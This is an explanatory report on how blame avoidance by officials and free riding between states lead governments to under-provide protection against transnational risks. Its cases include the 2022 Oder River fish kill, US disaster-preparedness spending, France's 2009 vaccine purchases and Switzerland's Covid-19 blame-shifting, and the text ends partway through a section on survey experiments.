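# Blame avoidance and coordination failure in governments' response to transnational risks

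## Risks that cross borders and the officials who answer for them

Some dangers, such as epidemics, failures of international banks and poison in shared rivers, can begin in one country and harm people in another. Governments often do less about them than would benefit their own citizens. Political scientists and economists say this happens because officials try to avoid blame and states leave one another to pay for protection.

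A small example is the river Oder, which rises in the Czech Republic, crosses western Poland and then forms part of the border with Germany. In July and August 2022, fish died along some 500 kilometres of it. Free, Van de Bund and colleagues (2023), in *An EU analysis of the ecological disaster in the Oder River*, put the toll at about 360 tonnes, roughly 250 of them on the Polish side. A toxic alga that normally lives in brackish water almost certainly killed the fish. It could thrive in the Oder because the river had become so salty, probably in part from industrial wastewater such as that from mines.

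A 1996 agreement obliged Poland to tell its neighbours about such an event at once. According to *Golden alga*, a summary by Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) of its investigation, Poland alerted Germany only after alarming signals had come from the German city of Frankfurt (Oder). Germany accused Poland of silence and delay. The Polish government complained about German reports of pesticides in the water, and its environment minister, Anna Moskwa, wrote on Twitter that "more fake news is being spread in Germany". A German ministry spokesman, quoted in DW's *Germany denies spreading 'fake news' on fish* (2022), regretted that Poland had read laboratory results as "an apportionment of blame".

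A transnational risk is a possible harm whose source, path or victims lie in more than one country. The term is broader than the closest legal concept, transboundary harm, which the International Law Commission's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) define as harm to persons, property or the environment in places under the control of a state other than the one where the activity takes place. The two states need not share a border, and a low probability of disastrous harm counts as a risk. This definition fits the Oder well, but it fits less well where the harm travels through trade. *Strengthening regional governance of transboundary climate risks* (Tanguy, 2023) gives the example of the 2011 floods in Thailand, which cut the output of electronic components and so hurt car and electronics makers in Japan, Europe and the United States.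 The harm to Japan did not come from any hazardous activity by Thai factories. *Cooperation in the Face of Transboundary Crisis* (Blondin, Boin and Ekengren, 2020) covers a still wider range, and its examples include the Ebola outbreak, the financial crisis and cyber-attacks.

Under-provision means that more protection would benefit the people it protects by more than it would cost. The Oder seems to be an example. NIK had reported extreme discharges of salt into the river's basin as early as 1999, yet in 2022 Poland's national crisis plan did not list river contamination as a risk. In 2024 the German environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, still found consistently high salt levels and thought another disaster possible. But this neglect is under-provision only if keeping the salt out would cost less than the damage it does. Otherwise, not paying for it was no mistake.

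### Blame and its avoidance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes blame as a wide range of responses to a wrongful or bad action, from beliefs and emotions to sanctions. For public officials, the sanctions hurt most. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) points out that blame endangers nearly everything an officeholder might want, including re-election, a career, a reputation and the chance to carry out a policy. In the Oder case, blame led to two dismissals. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported that Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki had removed the heads of the water authority and the environmental inspectorate.

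Blame avoidance is what officeholders do to escape responsibility for a harm or an unpopular decision. The idea goes back to *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986), which argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters feel losses more keenly than gains. Voters also give little credit for a disaster that never happens. Politicians therefore keep awkward matters off the agenda, find scapegoats and pass decisions to others. They may even give up powers that could have earned them credit.

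Hinterleitner and Sager separate what officials do before a blameworthy event from what they do after it. After the event, officials fight the accusation in public, as the Polish minister did on Twitter. Before it, they can try to keep an issue off the agenda, or delegate it so that another body is more directly connected to any failure. The earlier stage matters more for protection because the decision to fund it has to come before the harm.

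At that stage, officials respond to the threat as they perceive it. Hinterleitner and Sager note that a government may carry out an unpopular policy without feeling threatened if the public finds it hard to work out who is responsible. The same should hold for a government that neglects a danger. *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010), a psychology study in *Mind and Society*, offers a little experimental support. Participants judged a harm that came from negligence, and only their ratings of how far an actor had caused the harm predicted how much they blamed that actor; controllability and foreseeability did not. They also blamed an innocent actor less because of what the negligent one had caused. If voters judge governments in the same way, an official who failed to guard against a foreign polluter can expect the polluter to absorb much of the blame. That is a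 large assumption, because the study concerned a single case of negligence and no governments.

### Free riding and coordination failure

Free riding means benefiting from protection that others pay for while contributing little or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses the police as an example. When millions of people pay for a police service, any one of them could stop paying, keep the money and be just as safe. If many people reason this way, the service shrinks or disappears, and they are all worse off than if everyone had paid. The incentive is the same in the extreme case, where nobody contributes and there is no service left to benefit from.

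A coordination failure occurs when people end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than one they could have sustained if each had expected the others to do their part. An everyday example, also from the encyclopedia, is a missed meeting. Two friends agree to meet at the cathedral, but one goes to St Patrick's and the other to St Brendan's, and neither gains anything from the other's wasted walk.

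The two problems differ in what would happen if everyone knew what the others were going to do. The friends would meet, because neither would have a reason to go elsewhere. A taxpayer who learned that everybody else was paying for the police would, if anything, have a better reason to keep the money. A phone call would therefore solve the friends' problem, but getting the taxpayer to pay requires a change in incentives, such as a penalty. Governments face both kinds of problem, sometimes in the same negotiation. The distinction is less sharp when protection works only once enough states have joined.

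### A decision rule with two gaps

The following rule, which is a teaching device and not a result from the literature, expresses the official's motive and the state's motive in the same terms. Suppose a protective measure brings the world a benefit B, of which a share s falls at home, and imposes an immediate cost c on people at home. Let a be the chance that the public would trace a failure to the official who decides. The official gives weight to the home benefit only to the extent that somebody would notice its absence and know whom to hold responsible.

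| Point of view | The measure is worth taking if | Highest acceptable cost when B = 100, s = 0.2 and a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The world | c is below B | 100 |
| The nation | c is below sB | 20 |
| The official | c is below a × sB | 8 |

A measure that costs 12 and brings the nation 20 would leave the nation better off, but the official will not take it because the highest cost worthwhile for the official is 8. The accountability gap is the range of costs that are worthwhile for the nation but not for the official, in this example from 8 to 20. A measure costing 30 would benefit the world, but even a perfectly loyal official would refuse it because the nation would lose by it. The spillover gap is the range of costs that are worthwhile for the world but not for the nation, here from 20 to 100.

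Free riding is possible because a measure's benefits spill over to countries that did not adopt it. Suppose each of five identical countries can adopt a measure that costs it 30 and brings a benefit of 20 to every one of the five. A country that acts alone loses 10. If all five act, each receives 100 at a cost of 30, for a net gain of 70. But a country that holds back while the other four act receives 80 at no cost, which is 10 more than it would gain by joining them.

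Now suppose that countries inside the agreement restrict trade with any country that stays out, and that this costs the outsider 15. Holding back then yields 65, and each country prefers to take part as long as the others do. But no country wants to start alone, because it would still lose 10 and there would be no other members yet to punish those that stay out. The trade restrictions have turned a free-riding problem into a coordination problem. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy and social norms, describes the same change in climate policy and cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a success. The treaty worked partly because of the threat to restrict trade with countries outside it.

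Real values for s are hard to find, but the US government has published figures that imply one. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared two federal estimates of the damage from a metric ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The estimates were $50 for damage worldwide and $7 for damage inside the United States, which makes s about 0.14. A cut in emissions at $20 a ton was therefore worth making on the global estimate but not on the domestic one, although the science of how much harm a ton does was the same. Both estimates are now out of date. The domestic one should also be read with caution, because the Thai floods show that damage abroad can affect a country through supply chains, and an estimate that missed such effects would make s too low.

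Nobody publishes a comparable number for *a*. It also has to represent the official's own guess about the future, which can be wrong.

The Oder shows how hard it is to infer either gap from a single case. If dead fish were a fair measure of the damage, Poland's share of the benefit from a cleaner river would have been about 0.7, far too high for spillover alone to explain its long neglect of the salt. Low traceability plausibly explains part of the rest. NIK had to audit 20 separate bodies, and Free and colleagues could not establish the exact source of the pollution even after the event. The timing of the response also suggests that traceability mattered. From 27 July, reports of dead fish near Oława went to provincial governors and two ministers, but the national crisis centre acted only on 10 August, after a phone call from a private individual and reports in the media. Publicity raises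 a, but by then there were also many more dead fish, so an official unconcerned about blame might have acted on the same day.

Ignorance is another possible explanation for the years before the disaster. NIK, citing the Polish Society of Hydrobiologists, says there had been no Polish research on the alga before then, so officials may simply have believed that B was small. If they had put it at 50 in the worked example, the nation's limit would have been 10, and turning down a measure that cost 12 would have been an honest decision. A refusal alone therefore doesn't prove that either gap exists. A government may also refuse because it counts a benefit to a rival state as a loss to itself.

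The rule also assumes that officials dislike blame. This usually seems safe, but Flinders and Hinterleitner (2025), in *The politics of blame-seeking*, argue that some politicians deliberately provoke blame to show that they will break with convention, and then profit from the backlash. Their example is Boris Johnson's rise to the British premiership. For such a politician, a higher *a* might not increase protection, and might even reduce it. Officials who expect heavy blame for any accident may also spend more on protection than it is worth. The rule cannot represent this because *a* never rises above 1.

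Two questions remain, namely how large each gap is in practice and whether closing one widens or narrows the other. The arithmetic does not settle the second. Making officials fully answerable at home (a = 1) raises their limit from 8 to 20. They then adopt the measure costing 12 but not the one costing 30, because being more accountable to their own voters gives them no reason to spend money on foreigners.

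An agreement among the five countries closes the spillover gap instead, because each nation now gets 100 from joint action. If a stays at 0.4, the official's limit rises to 40, and both measures go ahead. But the accountability gap grows from 12 to 60, because an inattentive official now has much more national benefit to neglect. The value of a may also fall, since the public may find it harder to tell which government failed when five share a task. If a fell below 0.08, the official would accept less cost than before the agreement, and the countries would get less protection even though the spillover gap had closed.

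Pooling powers can also leave national leaders with the blame for decisions they only partly control, which gives them a reason to refuse an agreement. Leiden Security and Global Affairs, a Leiden University blog, describes this problem in the European Union's handling of electricity crises. Joint crisis bodies are bureaucratic, and national leaders still answer at home for decisions taken in Brussels. Shutting down a network is ultimately a political decision, and European leaders have so far resisted pooling more of their crisis powers.

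## Why preventing a disaster earns officials little credit

The theory of blame avoidance rests on the idea that voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains, which Weaver called negativity bias. If a policy gives half the electorate £80 each and takes £50 from each of the rest, the country as a whole gains. But if voters weigh a lost pound twice as heavily as a gained one, the policy loses its sponsor more goodwill than it gains, by 100 to 80. A politician who wants to stay in office will therefore first consider who would lose and whether they would know whom to blame.

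This explains why politicians keep costly choices off the agenda, pass the buck, find scapegoats, and desert losing positions for popular ones. It also explains why they might give up powers. A politician who lets a fixed formula set pensions can no longer win credit by raising them, but also escapes the blame when they fall short.

The bias has some laboratory support. In an experiment reported in *News, Politics, and Negativity*, viewers reacted more strongly and for longer to negative news than to positive news. Political opponents make use of this reaction. According to Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, negative messages increasingly dominate American policymaking as well as election campaigns, and usually lead to stalemate.

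Negativity bias alone does not explain why governments neglect prevention. Because a flood is a loss, voters who hate losses should gladly pay to avoid one. The bias works against prevention only if voters notice the tax that pays for the levee but not the flood that the levee stopped, and finding out whether they do requires evidence about how people vote.

### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They matched the vote in each county outside Alaska with the damage that storms, floods, fires and earthquakes had done to property and crops there, and with federal disaster spending in the county over the three years before the election. They sorted the spending by programme into relief and preparedness. Relief was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers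 for lost crops. Preparedness covered flood defences, training for firefighters and planning for hurricanes and earthquakes.

Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, because frequently flooded counties differ from others in many ways that would make a direct comparison misleading. They controlled for national influences on each election, such as a recession, as well as for the damage and the county's previous vote. In effect, they tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual.

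An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the vote share of the president's party, or about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the decision rule introduced earlier, the share *a* of a measure's national benefit that the official takes into account would therefore be close to zero for preparedness spending, at least as far as presidential elections determine it.

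Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Votes may not be the only reason. Officials at FEMA, the federal emergency agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief grew partly out of criticism after events such as the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. Critics had attacked the government for failing victims after the disasters, so the agency had most reason to improve its relief work.

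This imbalance is a mistake only if preparedness works. To find out, Healy and Malhotra estimated how much less damage a county suffered when preparedness spending there had been higher over the previous two election cycles. An extra 1% of spending went with 0.105% less damage. The rest is arithmetic:

- Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, counted as the three years before each vote, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
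- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so an extra 1% cost $6.7 million.
- Dividing the first by the second gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar, within one cycle.
- A levee lasts longer than that. Healy and Malhotra assumed that preparedness loses 6% of its effect each year and that money could earn 4% elsewhere, which makes each cycle's saving worth about two-thirds of the one before. All future savings then add up to about $15.

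The $15 estimate is too low in one respect, because it counts damage to property and crops but not deaths and injuries. It may still be too high as a guide to what more spending would achieve. It is an average over everything the government funded, and if officials fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less. It also counts only federal spending, although states often add matching funds. The estimate is imprecise too, since the published standard error implies a 95% range of very roughly $3 to $27. Even the bottom of that range is well above $1, so the case for spending more on American flood defences looks good, but the estimate cannot simply be applied to epidemics or bank failures.

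Healy and Malhotra also examined why preparedness spending earned no votes. Voters did not reward even projects that started and ended within a single presidential term, which suggests that the reason was not confusion over which president deserved the credit. They also did not consider only the final year before the election, or respond more to larger projects. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore respond to whether individuals receive the money as much as to whether it is spent on relief or prevention. The data could not settle this because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

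They had no measure of news coverage, which leaves open the most obvious explanation, that voters never heard about the levee.

### Whether voters are to blame

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, reply that election results show only what voters reward, which may differ from what they want. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should put prevention first and 20% said relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 had faded from the news, found somewhat less enthusiasm for spending in general but the same order of priorities.

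Respondents then considered hypothetical governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, while spending more on relief raised it by 1.5.

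People may support disaster prevention more in surveys than when they vote. To check, Gilens and colleagues examined state referendums on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of those that legislatures put on general-election ballots, compared with 75% of all such referendums. This is encouraging, but the 82% represents only nine of eleven referendums, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster. For example, California's $4.1 billion flood-protection measure passed in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded much of New Orleans.

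In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) tested whether voters undervalue preparedness because they don't know how well it works. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. A third of them first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average allocation to preparedness from about $44 million to about $50 million. In a second experiment, respondents considered a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Lowering its price from $14 million to $2 million raised support by less than five points on a hundred-point scale.

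Experience of disasters made even less difference. People who had lived through one, or whose county had suffered heavy damage, did not favor preparedness any more than others did. Support for preparedness was stronger among more patient people.

Bechtel and Mannino present their findings as an explanation of opposition to preparedness. Gilens and colleagues, more convincingly, read the same numbers as evidence of support. The median respondent who was not shown the Katrina figures gave preparedness 48% of the budget, while its actual share of federal disaster spending in Healy and Malhotra's data was about 6%. A government following public opinion could have increased preparedness spending several times over before meeting much resistance. The modest effect of the Katrina figures also fits this reading, since people who already favour prevention have less to learn from being told that it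 works.

Politicians don't seem to know this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research published in 2022 by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, which compared voters' views with state legislators' beliefs about them. Legislators thought that their constituents cared more about relief, but voters wanted more of both. According to Gilens and colleagues, the average respondent thought that the state should spend about six times as much on each. Legislators also gave less weight to public support for preparedness than to support for relief.

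They may have had a reason. Legislators who think voters don't want preparedness are wrong, but they could cite Healy and Malhotra's results to argue that it won't win votes, and showing them the polls wouldn't change that. The main fault therefore seems to lie in how little voters learn about prevention. The survey told people which governor had spent more on prevention and what it had cost, two facts that real voters seldom know. Voters also bear some of the responsibility, because the preference for cheques over cleared roads is their own.

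There is weak evidence from one American programme that governments can make prevention visible. In the late 1990s FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that, relative to 1996, the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did better in the 2000 election in participating counties than elsewhere. They could not rule out that other differences between the counties explained the result. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck one of the participating regions.

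### Hidden successes and false alarms

A government can publicize its spending on prevention, but it is much harder to show voters what the money achieved. To value a levee after a flood, people have to compare the damage they see with the damage that would have happened without it, which they cannot see. If the levee holds completely, there may be no news story. If no flood comes, the levee looks like waste, even if it was a sensible precaution. People who receive relief can easily judge its value because they know what life would be like without the cheque.

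This exposes officials to a second kind of blame, for having prepared too much. A simple model, again only an illustration, shows how the two kinds compete. Let *p* be the chance that the danger arrives during an official's term. Let *N* be the blame for negligence if it arrives and the official has not prepared, and *W* the blame for waste if the official has prepared and nothing happens. Assume also that preparation works well enough to spare the official any blame when the danger does arrive. An official who cares only about blame will then prepare if

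*p* × *N* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If a danger has a 10% chance of arriving, *N* has to be more than nine times as large as *W*. If the chance is 1%, *N* has to be more than 99 times as large. A rare danger can still be well worth guarding against for society if the harm would be great enough. But the size of the harm matters to the official only through *N*, which has something like a ceiling because a minister can lose office only once. Officials are therefore likely to neglect rare catastrophes more than frequent, moderate accidents.

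Political incentives can also favor prevention. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, another attack seemed likely, and an official who had allowed one could have expected severe blame. The United States invested heavily in airport security, which passengers see every time they fly. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security may even have received too much attention.

In 2009, as a new strain of influenza, H1N1, spread around the world from North America, France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine. Experts expected each person to need two doses, so this was enough for about 70% of the population. She also bought masks for a national reserve that held roughly a billion surgical masks by 2010. The pandemic turned out to be mild, one dose was enough for most people, and fewer than one in ten people in France were vaccinated. In January 2010 the government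 cancelled 50 million of the doses. Critics accused Bachelot of wasting public money to the benefit of drug companies, and both houses of parliament opened inquiries.

When Covid-19 reached France ten years later, the state reserve had shrunk to little more than 100 million surgical masks. Doctors and nurses ran short of them, and many people who remembered the affair said that Bachelot had been right. She returned to government in July 2020 as minister of culture.

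The mockery of Bachelot in 2010 may have contributed to the loss of the mask stockpile, since later ministers had little to gain from risking the same treatment. But masks also age, the authorities destroyed many that no longer met the standard, and the state had decided to leave part of the stockpiling to employers. Bachelot's critics had a point about the vaccine, because a smaller firm order with an option to buy more might have given much of the same protection for less money. However, the masks and the vaccine were separate decisions with different risks, and critics in 2010 treated them as a single mistake. The judgments of Bachelot in both 2010 and 2020 had little to do with what a careful minister could have known in the summer of 2009.

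### Pandemic promises after Covid-19

Even Covid-19 seems to have done little to make prevention popular with politicians. Voters had seen the harm of being unprepared, and more than 80 countries held elections in 2024. In *Analysing the engagement with pandemic preparedness, prevention and response*, Wenham and Potluru (2025) searched 43 party manifestos from 16 countries and the European Parliament elections for plans to prevent, prepare for or respond to pandemics. Four parties made specific pledges, six mentioned the subject briefly, and 33 did not mention it.

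Many of the manifestos did discuss Covid-19. In six of them, the party praised its own handling of the pandemic. Ireland's Fianna Fáil offered its record as a reason to trust its leaders, and Pakistan's Tehreek-e-Insaf boasted of an international ranking. Here too, politicians expected credit for the response. Six manifestos described the pandemic as something unlikely to recur soon. Britain's Conservatives called it a "once-in-a-generation" event and India's Bharatiya Janata Party a "once-in-a-century" one. A party that believes this can more easily justify having no plan for the next pandemic. Of the 43 parties, 29 promised to expand health care, where voters can see results such as a new hospital or a shorter waiting list.

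Wenham and Potluru think parties avoided the subject because the public was tired of the pandemic, because voters prefer hopeful stories, and because short electoral terms favour quick results. All three explanations are plausible, but counting manifestos cannot distinguish between them. The sample is also limited to documents in English, and 13 of the 43 come from Namibia. Moreover, a government can prepare for a pandemic without having promised to, and better hospitals help whether or not a manifesto links them to pandemics. Still, the silence extended beyond countries that publish in English. Antonio and Mahendradhata (2025), in *Pandemic amnesia*, found that the leading candidates in Indonesia's 2024 presidential election also largely neglected the subject.

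Public concern about disasters closer to home can fade just as fast. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but that can hardly explain such a large drop.

### When the danger starts abroad

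Prevention is even harder to see when the danger begins in another country. Voters may at least drive past a levee, but if their government pays to improve a laboratory overseas and the laboratory detects an outbreak before it spreads, they will see only the money going abroad. Only five of the parties that Wenham and Potluru studied called for an international approach, such as closer cooperation across borders. Others wrote about the pandemic as a matter of national defence, supply chains or self-reliance, which at least promise benefits at home.

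Officials may also have an excuse when a danger comes from abroad, if voters put part of the blame on a careless foreigner, as the 2010 experiment on negligence suggested they might. This is a conjecture, because none of the studies of disaster spending compared foreign dangers with domestic ones.

The excuse probably does not protect officials who botch the response. Nobody thought that George W. Bush had caused Hurricane Katrina, and the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast. The Republicans still lost heavily in the next two elections, and Healy and Malhotra suspect that early coverage of the mishandled emergency did lasting harm. An official facing a danger from abroad therefore has good reason to invest in a quick, visible response at home, but little reason to help stop the danger where it starts.

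Officials can share the blame for a disaster with the foreign country where it began, but they cannot do the same for a false alarm. The 2009 influenza came to France from abroad, but the decision to buy 94 million doses of vaccine was French, so the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, could not share the blame for it with Mexico or the United States. In the model, a foreign culprit reduces the blame for negligence (*N*) but not the blame for waste (*W*). If a danger has a 10% chance of arriving and there is no foreign culprit, an official will prepare only if the blame for negligence would be more than nine times the blame for waste. If a foreign culprit absorbs half the blame for negligence, the full blame for negligence must be more than 18 times the blame for waste.

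## How governments divide and shift responsibility at home

Officials can reduce the blame they face for negligence, which this report has so far treated as a fixed amount that they weigh against the cost of preparing. A minister who fears blame for an epidemic can buy masks or, often more cheaply, arrange for someone else to be held responsible for a shortage.

### Three kinds of strategy

In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood describes how officials avoid blame through what they say, how they allocate duties, and which policies and routines they choose. Switzerland's response to Covid-19 includes examples of the first two, and climate policy includes an example of the third.

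Presentational strategies try to change how the public sees a failure. Resodihardjo (2023), in *Blame Games*, lists three basic positions: there is no problem; there is a problem but somebody else is responsible; there is a problem and we are responsible. Many researchers expect officials to start with the first and move towards the third only as each defence fails. In April 2020 the Swiss health minister, Alain Berset, took a milder version of the second position before anybody had proved a failure. When discussing whether masks worked, he said the government had relied on experts from the beginning, which meant that the experts would share the blame if the mask policy turned out to be wrong.

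Governments use agency strategies when they assign duties so that another body is more likely to be blamed for any failure. When Switzerland closed its schools in March 2020, journalists asked whether day-care centres should close too. The national government replied that the decision belonged to the cantons, the country's regional governments.

Policy strategies limit blame through the choice of policy. A government under pressure over climate change can pass a small or symbolic reform, which shows concern but imposes few burdens that people would resent. It can also follow a fixed procedure and later cite it as an excuse.

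### Before and after the event

Hinterleitner and Sager call blame avoidance before an event anticipatory and blame avoidance after it reactive. They compare the first to a fox and the second to a lion, after Machiavelli's advice that princes be foxes to recognise traps and lions to frighten wolves. An official might hand a dangerous subject to an agency in anticipation of blame, or react to blame by defending a record to a parliamentary inquiry.

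In their account, a failure either goes unnoticed or becomes a public controversy, which the official then either survives or suffers for. If half of all failures become controversies and 40% of controversies lead to the minister's dismissal, a failure carries a 20% risk of dismissal. Once the controversy has begun, the minister can reduce only the 40%. A minister who starts earlier can reduce both figures, by making the subject less visible and by lining up somebody else to blame. If both fall by half, the risk of dismissal drops to 5% although the failure is as likely as before, so the minister has only a quarter of the original incentive to prevent it.

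Anticipatory blame avoidance probably damages preparedness more than the reactive kind, because it also affects who has the mandate, staff and budget before a crisis. But reactive blame avoidance can weaken preparedness too, since officials who expect to talk their way out of trouble have less reason to prepare. It can also harm the next response. Resodihardjo points out that people who fear dismissal are reluctant to tell an inquiry what went wrong.

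Politicians who delegate a task give up the chance to claim credit for it, but prevention earns little credit anyway. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes a psychology experiment that found a similar preference for delegating in ordinary office life. Participants imagined that they or their bosses needed a hotel room for a business trip. They more often left the choice to an office manager when the room was for the boss, especially if the options were two-star hotels rather than five-star ones. Like politicians, the participants had reason to hand over a decision if somebody important might dislike the result, although choosing a hotel is very different from running an epidemic service.

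It is much harder to show that governments design their institutions to avoid blame, because when they anticipate blame and successfully avoid it, there is no controversy to study. Officials can also exploit divisions of duty that already existed for other reasons, as the Swiss government could with its cantons. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore suggest comparing policy areas with high and low risks of blame to see whether the riskier ones have more arrangements that spread responsibility.

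### Why three agencies may do less than one

Responsibility is diffuse when no single body clearly answers for a failure. Suppose a failure will occur unless some agency prevents it. Prevention is a burden of 4 for the agency that acts, and blame for the failure is a burden of 10. If one agency is answerable, it acts to avoid the blame. If three agencies would split the blame equally, each faces only 3.3, which is less than the burden of prevention. None of them acts, and the failure occurs, although the three together lose 10 by it.

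With two agencies, the blame is 5 each, which still exceeds the cost of acting, 4. Either agency would act if it were sure the other would not, but each would prefer that the other act. If they cannot agree on who acts, the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is for each to act 20% of the time. An agency that waits then faces an 80% chance of blame worth 5, an expected loss of 4, which equals the cost of acting. The chance that neither acts is 64%. Adding a second responsible agency can therefore turn certain protection into failure in most cases, even though each agency alone has enough reason to act.

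The three agencies could do better by splitting the bill, at 1.3 each. The five countries in the first section faced a similar problem, but agencies have a common superior. A prime minister can order one of them to act or make all three pay. Whether the prime minister steps in depends on how much of the blame would reach their office.

The example also assumes that the public divides a fixed amount of blame equally. If people blamed every agency in full, each would face 10. Dividing the duty would then do less harm, but each agency would still prefer to let another act, and in the same kind of standoff all three would fail to act about a quarter of the time. If people gave up trying to work out who was responsible, each agency might face less than 3.3. The Oder disaster, after which Polish auditors had to examine 20 separate bodies, looks closer to this case. Research on the European Union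 by Tim Heinkelmann-Wild and Bernhard Zangl, which Resodihardjo summarises, suggests another possibility, that outsiders who cannot tell who made a policy tend to blame whoever carried it out. The blame is then concentrated again, but it may fall on a body that lacked the money or authority to prevent the failure.

### Blame in a long crisis

A government may find it harder to hide behind divided responsibilities once a crisis has lasted for weeks and affects everyone. *Blame avoidance in hard times* (Hinterleitner, Honegger and Sager, 2022) examines how this changes the blame, using the Covid-19 pandemic in Switzerland. The cantons normally make many public health decisions. On 16 March 2020 the Federal Council, the seven-member national government, took over the main ones under emergency law. By the paper's dating, it ended the emergency on 26 April, and the cantons gradually regained their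 powers. The same ministers therefore dealt with the same virus under divided, then concentrated, then again divided responsibility.

The researchers studied seven press conferences between March and December 2020 at which at least three ministers explained major decisions. They counted 172 statements that held cantons, citizens or experts responsible for something bad that had happened or might happen. Their broad definition includes open complaints that some people had broken the rules, but also appeals such as "this crisis needs each and every one of us", which they treat as disguised blame.

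| Target of the blame | Before the emergency (1 conference) | During it (4 conferences) | After it (2 conferences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantons | 14 (52%) | 41 (44%) | 35 (67%) |
| Citizens | 9 (33%) | 41 (44%) | 15 (29%) |
| Experts | 4 (15%) | 11 (12%) | 2 (4%) |

Hinterleitner and colleagues conclude that the government preferred to blame the cantons, and blamed citizens instead when emergency powers made blaming the cantons less believable. During the emergency, ministers complained more openly that people had not followed the measures. Afterwards, they blamed the cantons bluntly and citizens only in vague terms. Experts' share of the blame fell slightly during the emergency, contrary to the prediction that it would rise. The researchers attribute this to the first weeks of the pandemic, when ministers knew so little that they relied heavily on scientific advice.

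Statements blaming citizens hardly changed, from 9 per press conference before the emergency to about 10 during it and 7.5 after it. Those blaming cantons fell from 14 to about 10, then rose to 17.5. Citizens' larger share of the blame during the emergency therefore mostly reflects the drop in statements blaming cantons. The fall in the cantons' share from 52% to 44% could easily be due to chance, because the first figure comes from 27 statements at a single press conference. The rise to 67% after the emergency is much less likely to be due to chance.

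That jump shows how quickly a national government can shift blame once duties are divided again. Late in the year, when infections were critical, the Federal Council said it had called on the worst-affected cantons to act and some had hesitated. Divided responsibility could well cause such hesitation, because a canton that closes its restaurants bears the cost while its neighbours share the benefit. But the remark was also an attempt to shift blame, and a count of statements at press conferences cannot show whether the cantons did less than a single authority would have done. The study also covers only one country, with an unusually polite political culture, and suggests that other governments might blame their citizens more openly.

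### Climate policy as a long under-reaction

Governments have more room to delay action on climate change than on a virus that fills hospitals within weeks. In 2017 the political scientists Howlett and Kemmerling described climate policy as a sustained under-reaction, which governments can keep up for as long as they manage the blame. Governments may deny the problem, pass small or symbolic reforms, or present the damage as unavoidable. On this account, they turn to more substantial measures only when the damage has become so visible that the public no longer accepts that it is unavoidable.

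Governments can make a problem look unavoidable by saying that no country can solve it alone. Howlett and Kemmerling accept that this difficulty is real, but observe that governments also cite it where it seems to apply poorly. The United States, for example, has cited fears of foreign competition, although classic theories of international cooperation imply that a dominant country should find such problems easiest to overcome.

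If they are right, officials can use other countries' free riding as an excuse to avoid blame. An official who neglects a benefit at home, like the one in the first section's example, would rather tell voters that other countries refuse to do their share than admit the neglect. The excuse is easy to check in principle, because free riding abroad is no reason to refuse a measure that would leave the nation better off even if no other country acted. But governments and their critics will disagree about how much the benefit at home is worth.

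The theory's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome, since inaction can be read as successful blame management and action as failed blame management. A proper test would measure blame separately from policy, then check whether policy follows. Weak responses may also have other explanations. Peters, Jordan and Tosun (2017), in *Over-reaction and under-reaction in climate policy*, start from institutional theory and ask when organisations respond proportionately to changes around them. A ministry with rules and habits suited to older tasks might respond too weakly even if nobody in it feared blame.

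When Simon Fraser University (2023) asked Howlett about the most important innovations in climate policy, Howlett called the lack of them "very disappointing" and said that trying to explain the lack had led to research on credit and blame.

### Does deflecting blame work?

All these strategies rest on the assumption that officials gain by blaming somebody else. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, tested this assumption with survey experiments in the United States. In one, nearly 2,000 members of a nationally representative panel read about a mayor whose city had flooded. Other experiments, on samples of about 1,000 people recruited online, concerned a collapsed bridge, a budget shortfall, a deadly heat wave and the real case of lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan.

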